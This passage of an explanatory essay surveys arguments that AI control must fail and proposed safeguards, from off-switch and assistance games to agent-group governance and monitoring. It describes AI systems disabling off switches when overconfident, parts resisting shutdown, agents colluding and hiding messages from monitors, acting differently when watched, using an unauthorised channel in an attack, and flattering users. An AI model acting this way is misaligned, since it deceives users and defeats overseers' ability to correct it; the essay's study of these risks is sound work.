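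The theory depends on the difference in material. *The Control Problem*, by Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with Landry on the argument, points out that AI hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. Factories that make silicon wafers already use heat and chemicals that would kill a person. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* raised the case of bioengineered creatures that did the work of AI, and the answer was that the theory would hardly apply to them, if at all.

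### Must control always fall short?

The argument depends on its fifth step. Unforeseen changes are almost inevitable, and some will probably favour growth, but whether they accumulate depends on how fast they spread and how fast the AI removes them.

Suppose ten harmful parts appear by accident every year. If the AI's controls shrink the existing stock by 30 percent a year, after allowing for any copies the parts make of themselves, the number settles at about 33. If the stock instead grows by 10 percent a year despite the controls, it reaches about 1.4 million after a century. The accidents are the same in both cases, and nobody can predict any of them. The fifth step amounts to the claim that the second case always happens eventually.

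*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* aims only to show that the theory is plausible, and it leaves a proof of this step out of scope. Its author takes no position on whether the theory is true, and has said in discussion that he cannot explain the mathematics behind this step. Several readers identified the step as the crux of the argument, and one asked for a link to the proof. Ellen answered that formal reasoning would be pointless until people understand the premises and how they correspond to reality. That may be true, but outsiders still have no proof to check.

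Landry supports the step by citing the mathematical result that no program can determine, for an arbitrary program, whether it has a given property. He says this rules out even approximate prediction in general. He is right that the result concerns general cases, but for that reason it does not rule out an AI that uses only designs it can check, or one that removes harmful parts after they appear without having predicted them.

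Landry also supports the step by claiming that a more powerful AI needs a more powerful control system, which is itself more complicated and makes more consequential mistakes. He thinks that the need for control grows faster than the supply, and that control becomes impossible beyond some level of complexity. This would establish the step if he could show it. But the difficulty of controlling something doesn't simply rise with the number of its parts. A thermostat has a few parts and controls a room with more than 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, because it only has to keep one quantity within limits. Keeping Earth habitable is much harder, since it involves many quantities at once, but still much easier than controlling every part of an AI.

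Defenders of the theory answer that the controller has to know which quantities matter, and that disasters come from factors the designers' model left out. They say that deciding what to include is a separate problem, which another layer of control does not solve. They cite another Boeing accident, in January 2024, when a 737 MAX lost a panel in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. Two earlier fatal crashes had already led everyone involved to tighten their controls. Their account fairly describes many accidents, but it shows only that control sometimes fails, which hardly anyone denies. It does not show that failures must build up until everyone is dead. Air travel has become far safer over the decades, partly because investigators add the missing factor to the model after each accident.

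### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that an AI could use redundancy, running many separate systems that monitor its values for drift, check one another and vote on repairs. If three monitors fail independently and each misses one harmful change in 100, only one in a million gets past all three. One critic imagines a hundred or even ten thousand layers, and doubts that evolution could break them all at once.

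Ellen accepts that backups work well in aircraft, but notes that aircraft software is not constantly rewriting itself, and that more components can interact in many more ways. Selection also makes a part that slips past one monitor more likely to slip past the others, especially if the same AI designed them all. If all three monitors have the same blind spot, they miss one change in 100, not one in a million. Redundancy is therefore less effective than simple multiplication suggests, though not useless.

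Other critics ask how long the predicted outcome would take, since anything possible will happen given infinite time, but people care about centuries. Landry says his argument doesn't depend on infinite time, and speaks of a few hundred years or a handful of generations. He does not derive these figures in the discussion, and evolution is often slow or weak. For example, natural selection favours having children, yet people in many countries have far fewer than their grandparents did. Defenders could reply that two generations are too few for selection to respond, and that machines may copy and change themselves much faster than people. They would then need to estimate how much faster, and how quickly the controls improve.

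Another objection is that an aligned AI could understand the argument as well as Landry does, and might stop modifying itself, merge its parts or shut down. One critic proposes an AI that helps humanity for 20 years and then destroys itself, so it would only have to resist evolution for that long. Ellen and Landry answer that by the time the AI notices the problem, some of its parts may already resist being switched off, and a shutdown would favour those parts. Landry also says that an AI that found alignment with people impossible might give up on it and pursue something else.

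The answer about resistant parts is plausible for an AI that already runs factories all over the world. As a defender of the theory conceded, it is much less plausible for an AI still in a laboratory, which may only need to persuade its makers to stop. Doctors usually keep caring about patients they learn they cannot save, so the suggestion that the AI would lose interest in people assumes that its concern for them was weak to begin with.

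Some critics also say that the right comparison is with a world without such an AI. People cannot foresee every danger either, and a powerful and well-meaning AI would handle many dangers better than they would. If humanity would otherwise die out in 50 years, an AI that eventually fails after a million years is a great improvement. The theory's defenders reply that people depend on the living world, which gives them a lasting reason to stop before they ruin it, a reason that a self-sufficient AI would lack. This difference in incentives is real, but an aligned AI would have another reason to stop, because it cares about people. The two sides disagree about whether that reason would survive.

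Finally, the theory only covers machines that can maintain themselves without people. An AI that needs human miners, engineers and power-station staff falls outside it, so an aligned AI could stay outside it by refusing to automate the last few tasks, even if it were able to. Defenders of the theory reply that somebody else would then build an AI without that restraint, which would outcompete the careful one. This may well be right, but it depends on competition between people and firms rather than on a mathematical limit to what control can achieve, and an enforceable agreement could change the outcome of that competition.

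## Which arrangements of people and AI are safer

Besides enforceable agreements between firms, researchers have proposed many other safeguards, from AIs that let people overrule them to rules for whole populations of agents. They have tested few of these with real people, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations.

### An AI that knows it may be wrong

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI has to infer the goal from what the person does, so it has a reason to treat a correction as useful information.

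In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when an AI would let a person switch it off. In their model, an AI considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never errs would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An AI designed to serve her interests therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch.

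If she makes the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, she allows a good action with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, still better than acting at once. With an error rate of *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it loses its advantage over acting at once when *e* reaches 40 percent.

That is also the AI's chance of being wrong. In this example, the AI does better by waiting only if the person is wrong less often than the AI would be.

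| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect person | Waiting for one who errs 30% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 5 | 20% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1% |

An AI that becomes more accurate will defer less to people, which is reasonable if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an AI that is wrong 20 percent of the time and believes it is wrong 1 percent of the time would ignore people who could have corrected it.

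For an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, they derive a general formula for how much it gains by waiting instead of taking its next best option:

*gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c*

Here μ is the value the AI expects the action to have, and σ², the variance of its beliefs, measures its uncertainty. *s* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the AI is unsure and her choices depend on what is good for her. Designers can't simply make the AI as unsure as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

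The arrangement addresses the danger that an AI acts on a mistaken idea of what people want before they can object. It depends on people judging well enough and on the AI being as uncertain as it should be about what they want. The model covers only one decision, and the AI can learn only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with other sources of information might disable the off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

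The model also doesn't cover an AI that changes what its user wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to differ from round to round, but it fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so nothing the AI does can affect them. The theory therefore doesn't apply to Bob, whom an AI could lead to believe in conspiracy theories.

Asking also takes people's time. If we subtract 1 for the person's effort in considering a proposal, waiting for someone who errs 30 percent of the time is worth only 2, no better than acting at once. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) therefore includes the effort of evaluating proposals in the AI's planning. This could help when reviewers are tired, provided the AI estimates their effort correctly.

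### Orders from people who make mistakes

An AI could avoid these calculations by obeying every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an obedient robot with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what best satisfies those preferences. They proved that if the person sometimes gives a poor order, the best possible robot of the second kind will sometimes disobey and will do better on average than the obedient one.

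The proof assumes that the robot knows everything the person might care about. Suppose a woman with a gluten allergy keeps ordering gluten-free bread, which is more expensive and less tasty. A shopping robot that can consider only price and taste would treat her orders as mistakes and buy ordinary bread. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the relevant features could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots that considered all the relevant features and some irrelevant ones still did better than an obedient robot, and they disobeyed less often than robots with exactly the right features.

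Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether preferences it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders fail this test, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. It would not help if the owner had overlooked the same thing as the robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

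### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI does not. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, but she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

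| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission but can't say which code it has, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So she does best when the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI wants what she wants.

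If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would get every case right, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always leave the decision to a rational person if it can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the person only somewhat more information, or letting the AI send only a limited message, can make it best for the AI to defer less often.

Human oversight is harder when an AI has more information than it can pass on to a reviewer, as when it has read a million lines of code. A loyal AI may then serve the reviewer better on average by making more of the decisions itself, but she gradually loses control. Designers who want people to stay in charge may have to accept somewhat worse results.

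### Several principals

An AI that serves several people who want different things cannot fully satisfy them all. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) adds that these people may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose one flatmate prefers 18 degrees and the other prefers 22, and a robot sets the heating to the average of what they seem to want, which is 20. If the first acts as if she wanted 14, the robot sets the heating to 18, as she prefers. The second can respond by acting as if he wanted 26, which brings the temperature back to 20 but leaves the robot wrong about what both of them want.

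The paper derives an impossibility result from Gibbard's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards people for acting against their true preferences.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid this problem. People first do some work for themselves, and the robot learns from watching them before it helps. If enough of the total benefit comes from their own work, they lose more by pretending than they gain. The first flatmate would not pretend to like 14 degrees if she had to keep her own room at that temperature all day and the robot controlled only the kitchen in the evening.

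This method addresses conflicts between users, but it depends on people continuing to do much of the work. If AI takes over most of it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people's behaviour will reveal less about what they want. The method also leaves out anyone the robot doesn't count as a principal, such as a bystander.

### A test in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the building game Minecraft. A player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

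With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses were wrong. The new method trains a neural network to predict what the player will do and which actions will turn out to be right, then uses those predictions to search through possible next steps. With a simulated player, this method reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 percent.

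Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained mainly to imitate people, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that the approach can work outside toy examples and that people find it useful, but weaker evidence about safety. Each mistake affected only one block, the plan of the house stayed the same, there were no bystanders, and the assistant could not gain by changing what the player wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in a similar way, but a chatbot would face all the complications that were absent from the game.

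### Penalties for side effects

An AI can do exactly what its user asked and still damage something nobody mentioned. To discourage this, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 giving an AI an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for clearing a workshop quickly by throwing away tools that three later jobs might need, or 8 points for clearing it slowly and keeping the tools. If it loses 1 point for each job it makes impossible, the quick method is worth only 7 points, so it chooses the slow one. If it loses only half a point per job, the quick method is worth 8.5 points, so it throws the tools away.

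With a simple version of this reward, the robot might stop someone from eating the last sandwich so that it could still serve it later. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by asking what would have remained possible if the robot had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. If the sandwich would have been eaten anyway, the robot has no reason to protect it. In small simulated worlds, this method avoided side effects better than a plain penalty for irreversible actions.

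Such a reward might have restrained the simulated assistant that trapped a bystander behind a box, but it would not change the route adviser's behavior, because one more driver on a narrow road delays each of the others by about half a second and makes no task impossible. A penalty equal to the total delay a driver causes the others would work. The first driver to take the new link saves 25 minutes and delays the other drivers by a total of 20 minutes. Once 500 drivers use the link, the saving and the total delay are both 22.5 minutes, so the adviser would stop recommending it at 500 drivers, which is the best number.

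A penalty can deal with externalities if someone knows which effect to count and how much it matters. Großmann accepts that rewards like Krakovna's can reduce side effects in controlled settings, but thinks they are much harder to apply in society. A designer can list the future tasks in a simulated room but not in a city.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to prove that an AI meets a safety specification within a model of the world. Others can check the proof.

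Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir, and a proof shows that, if its model of the reservoir is right, the chance of a flood is at most 1 in 10,000 each year. If there is a 2 percent chance that the model omits something important, such as a landslide or an operator who opens a gate by hand, and nobody knows the risk in that case, the total risk could be as high as about 2 percent. Lowering this figure requires a better model or evidence that the missing factor does little harm, and a more rigorous proof would not help. Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots was this kind of gap in a model.

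The method is more promising for narrow claims, for example that an off switch works or that an agent cannot exceed its spending limit. Checking them requires a model of a computer or a bank account, not of society, though someone still has to choose the right limits. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues sets out a research agenda and does not report a trial with people.

### Limited parts under human direction

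In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should block AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, because many of their risks would remain even if alignment succeeded. He proposes building "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of these properties or has it only to a limited degree.

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre suggests combining such tools into systems. In drug research, for example, one AI could predict the shapes of proteins and another could search the literature, while ordinary software checked the doses and scientists decided what to try next. The system could be powerful even though no part could run the project alone. The parts should communicate in a form that people can read, even if another form would be faster. Any part that acts on its own needs a guarantee, meaning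 a number for its chance of failure and a reason to believe that number.

The arrangement directly addresses gradual disempowerment because the system still needs people. It also fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that pairs did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though those experiments did not test systems like this one.

However, a system made of limited AIs can still be unsafe. The AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied overlooked ethics partly because each agent saw only its share of the work. The scientists would have to watch for this, and they could become overloaded, as the reviewers at the software company did. A rival that let its AIs exchange results directly would also work faster, so Aguirre wants legal caps on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. His arrangement therefore depends on governments that can enforce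 these rules.

He calls Tool AI "probably, in principle" manageable, if there is the will and coordination to manage it. He limits this judgement to systems about as powerful as the best of early 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. He admits that pushing a system very far on one of the three properties tends to increase the other two. The essay gives reasons and comparisons with other industries, but reports no trial of a composite system.

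He also suggests giving AI assistants a legal duty to put their users' interests first. This would help against companies that use assistants to persuade their own customers, but not the manager's colleagues, because the assistant that booked their meeting rooms was already completely loyal to the manager.

### Idealised humans as the final authority

All these arrangements rely on people's judgement somewhere, and Wei Dai worries that this judgement may go wrong. He has sketched what he calls a hybrid approach, in which the AI's ultimate goal would be whatever idealised humans would settle on after long reflection. These humans could be, for example, detailed simulations of human brains that live with others in a safe, familiar virtual environment.

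Running such simulations would take far too much computing power, so the AI would start with a hint that it can serve this goal by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupted, a more powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the original goal directly, which would stay the same even if Bob changed.

The approach depends on idealised humans being better judges than real people. One researcher said she would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised ones who judged it from afar. Another replied that idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. She accepted this, but noted that they might refuse a very painful experience even if they needed it to decide well. They might also guess that they were in a simulation and behave differently, or favour themselves over the real people they were meant to represent.

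A bigger problem is that the AI could overrule everyone alive once it judged them to be corrupted. People could not easily tell this apart from a failure in the AI's own reasoning, and they could no longer correct the AI. It would be safer for the AI to use its estimate of what idealised humans would think only as a reason to warn people and ask them to reconsider. That would sometimes fail to help people like Bob, but it would leave humans in charge.

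A more modest idea is to train the people who supervise AI to judge more carefully. This could help developers build a better AI, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that trained supervisors can't replace the users whose wants the AI will later serve. Nobody can yet test the full hybrid approach, because nobody can simulate a human brain in the necessary detail.

### Rules for groups of agents

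Testing agents one at a time doesn't show how they will behave as a group, so some researchers want to govern the group. Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a machine-readable set of rules that defines who may take an action, who can observe it, what consequences it has for the agent and how the system records evidence. They aim to make following the rules the best choice for each agent, however it was trained.

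Suppose two AI sellers can each gain £100 by colluding, and the system detects collusion 25 percent of the time. If they keep the gain when caught, the fine must exceed £400 to make collusion unprofitable. If the sellers then learn to hide their signals in ordinary product descriptions and detection falls to 5 percent, the fine must exceed £2,000.

In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues placed AI agents in a simulated market where they could collude by dividing the market. The experiment compared agents without rules, agents instructed not to collude, and agents under rules that the system enforced while they traded. Agents colluded least under the enforced rules. This supports the view that telling agents to behave well is not enough, but no people took part, and real regulators would have less information than the system that ran the simulation.

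In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) draws on research into human institutions. He begins with the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 joined the attack. He concludes that designers have to study the informal practices that agents develop as well as the formal rules.

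He proposes seven principles and applies them to a scientific journal that AI agents write, review and edit.

| Principle | Application in the journal | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in return for benefits | Operators must review others' work before submitting their own | Superficial reviews, or agents that trade favours |
| Accountable authority | Editors earn their position by performance, and authors can appeal | Editors may conform to protect their scores |
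| Separate functions | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance | The two assessments may be harder to coordinate |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers use different models where possible and judge before reading other reviews | Reviewers may miss what others already know |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and later challenges | Too many challenges, or strategic ones |
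| Human direction | People set the research goals and agents choose the methods | Agents may pursue measurable goals too narrowly |
| Adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them | Agents may find ways round the new rules too |

The reviewing rule addresses lost friction. If every paper needs three reviews and each operator must supply three per submission, the supply of reviews grows with the number of papers. The rule doesn't suit every institution. A planning office, for example, can't ask citizens to review each other's objections. Independent judgement addresses shared errors and the influence of whichever agent speaks first, but it depends on real differences between the models.

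Törnberg stresses that principles from human institutions may fail for agents that people can copy or replace, and he wants researchers to compare identical groups of agents under different rules. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that follows most of the principles, but he does not yet report results from it. Such experiments would be quicker and cheaper than reforming human institutions, but they could miss how people respond, which is the source of many of the difficulties in this debate.

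### Continuous monitoring and repair

Großmann doubts that any arrangement can be certified as safe in advance. He recommends that developers assess likely social effects during training, track actual effects after release and work with affected institutions to respond to problems. If AI agents began flooding a public office with submissions, for instance, the developer might limit how many its agents could file while the office changed its procedures. People and organisations that deploy agents should remain identifiable and accountable for what the agents do.

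This could help with almost any of the failures described so far, since nobody has to predict them. As with other steering by feedback, people must still notice the harm and be able to stop it in time. Speed matters a great deal, because a harmful practice that doubles every month grows by less than a fifth in a week but becomes 64 times as large in six months. A developer can change a model within days, while a parliament may need years to pass a law.

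Großmann's own argument also raises doubts about monitoring. He cites research suggesting that monitors work less well when agents know someone is watching, and that agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary text. But an aligned AI has no obvious reason to hide from its principal. Some social effects, such as a growing backlog of appeals, are also easy to see, though changes in what people want are much harder to detect.

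He reports no trial of the whole approach. Researchers have proposed testing whether monitoring, sanctions and repair keep AI agents from overusing shared computing resources, but the tests would not involve the public. The closest real example may be OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

To detect slower changes, developers would have to follow the same people over months, which the study of conversations with Claude did not do. Doing this would show more about how AI affects them, but many people would reasonably object to a company monitoring their beliefs that closely.
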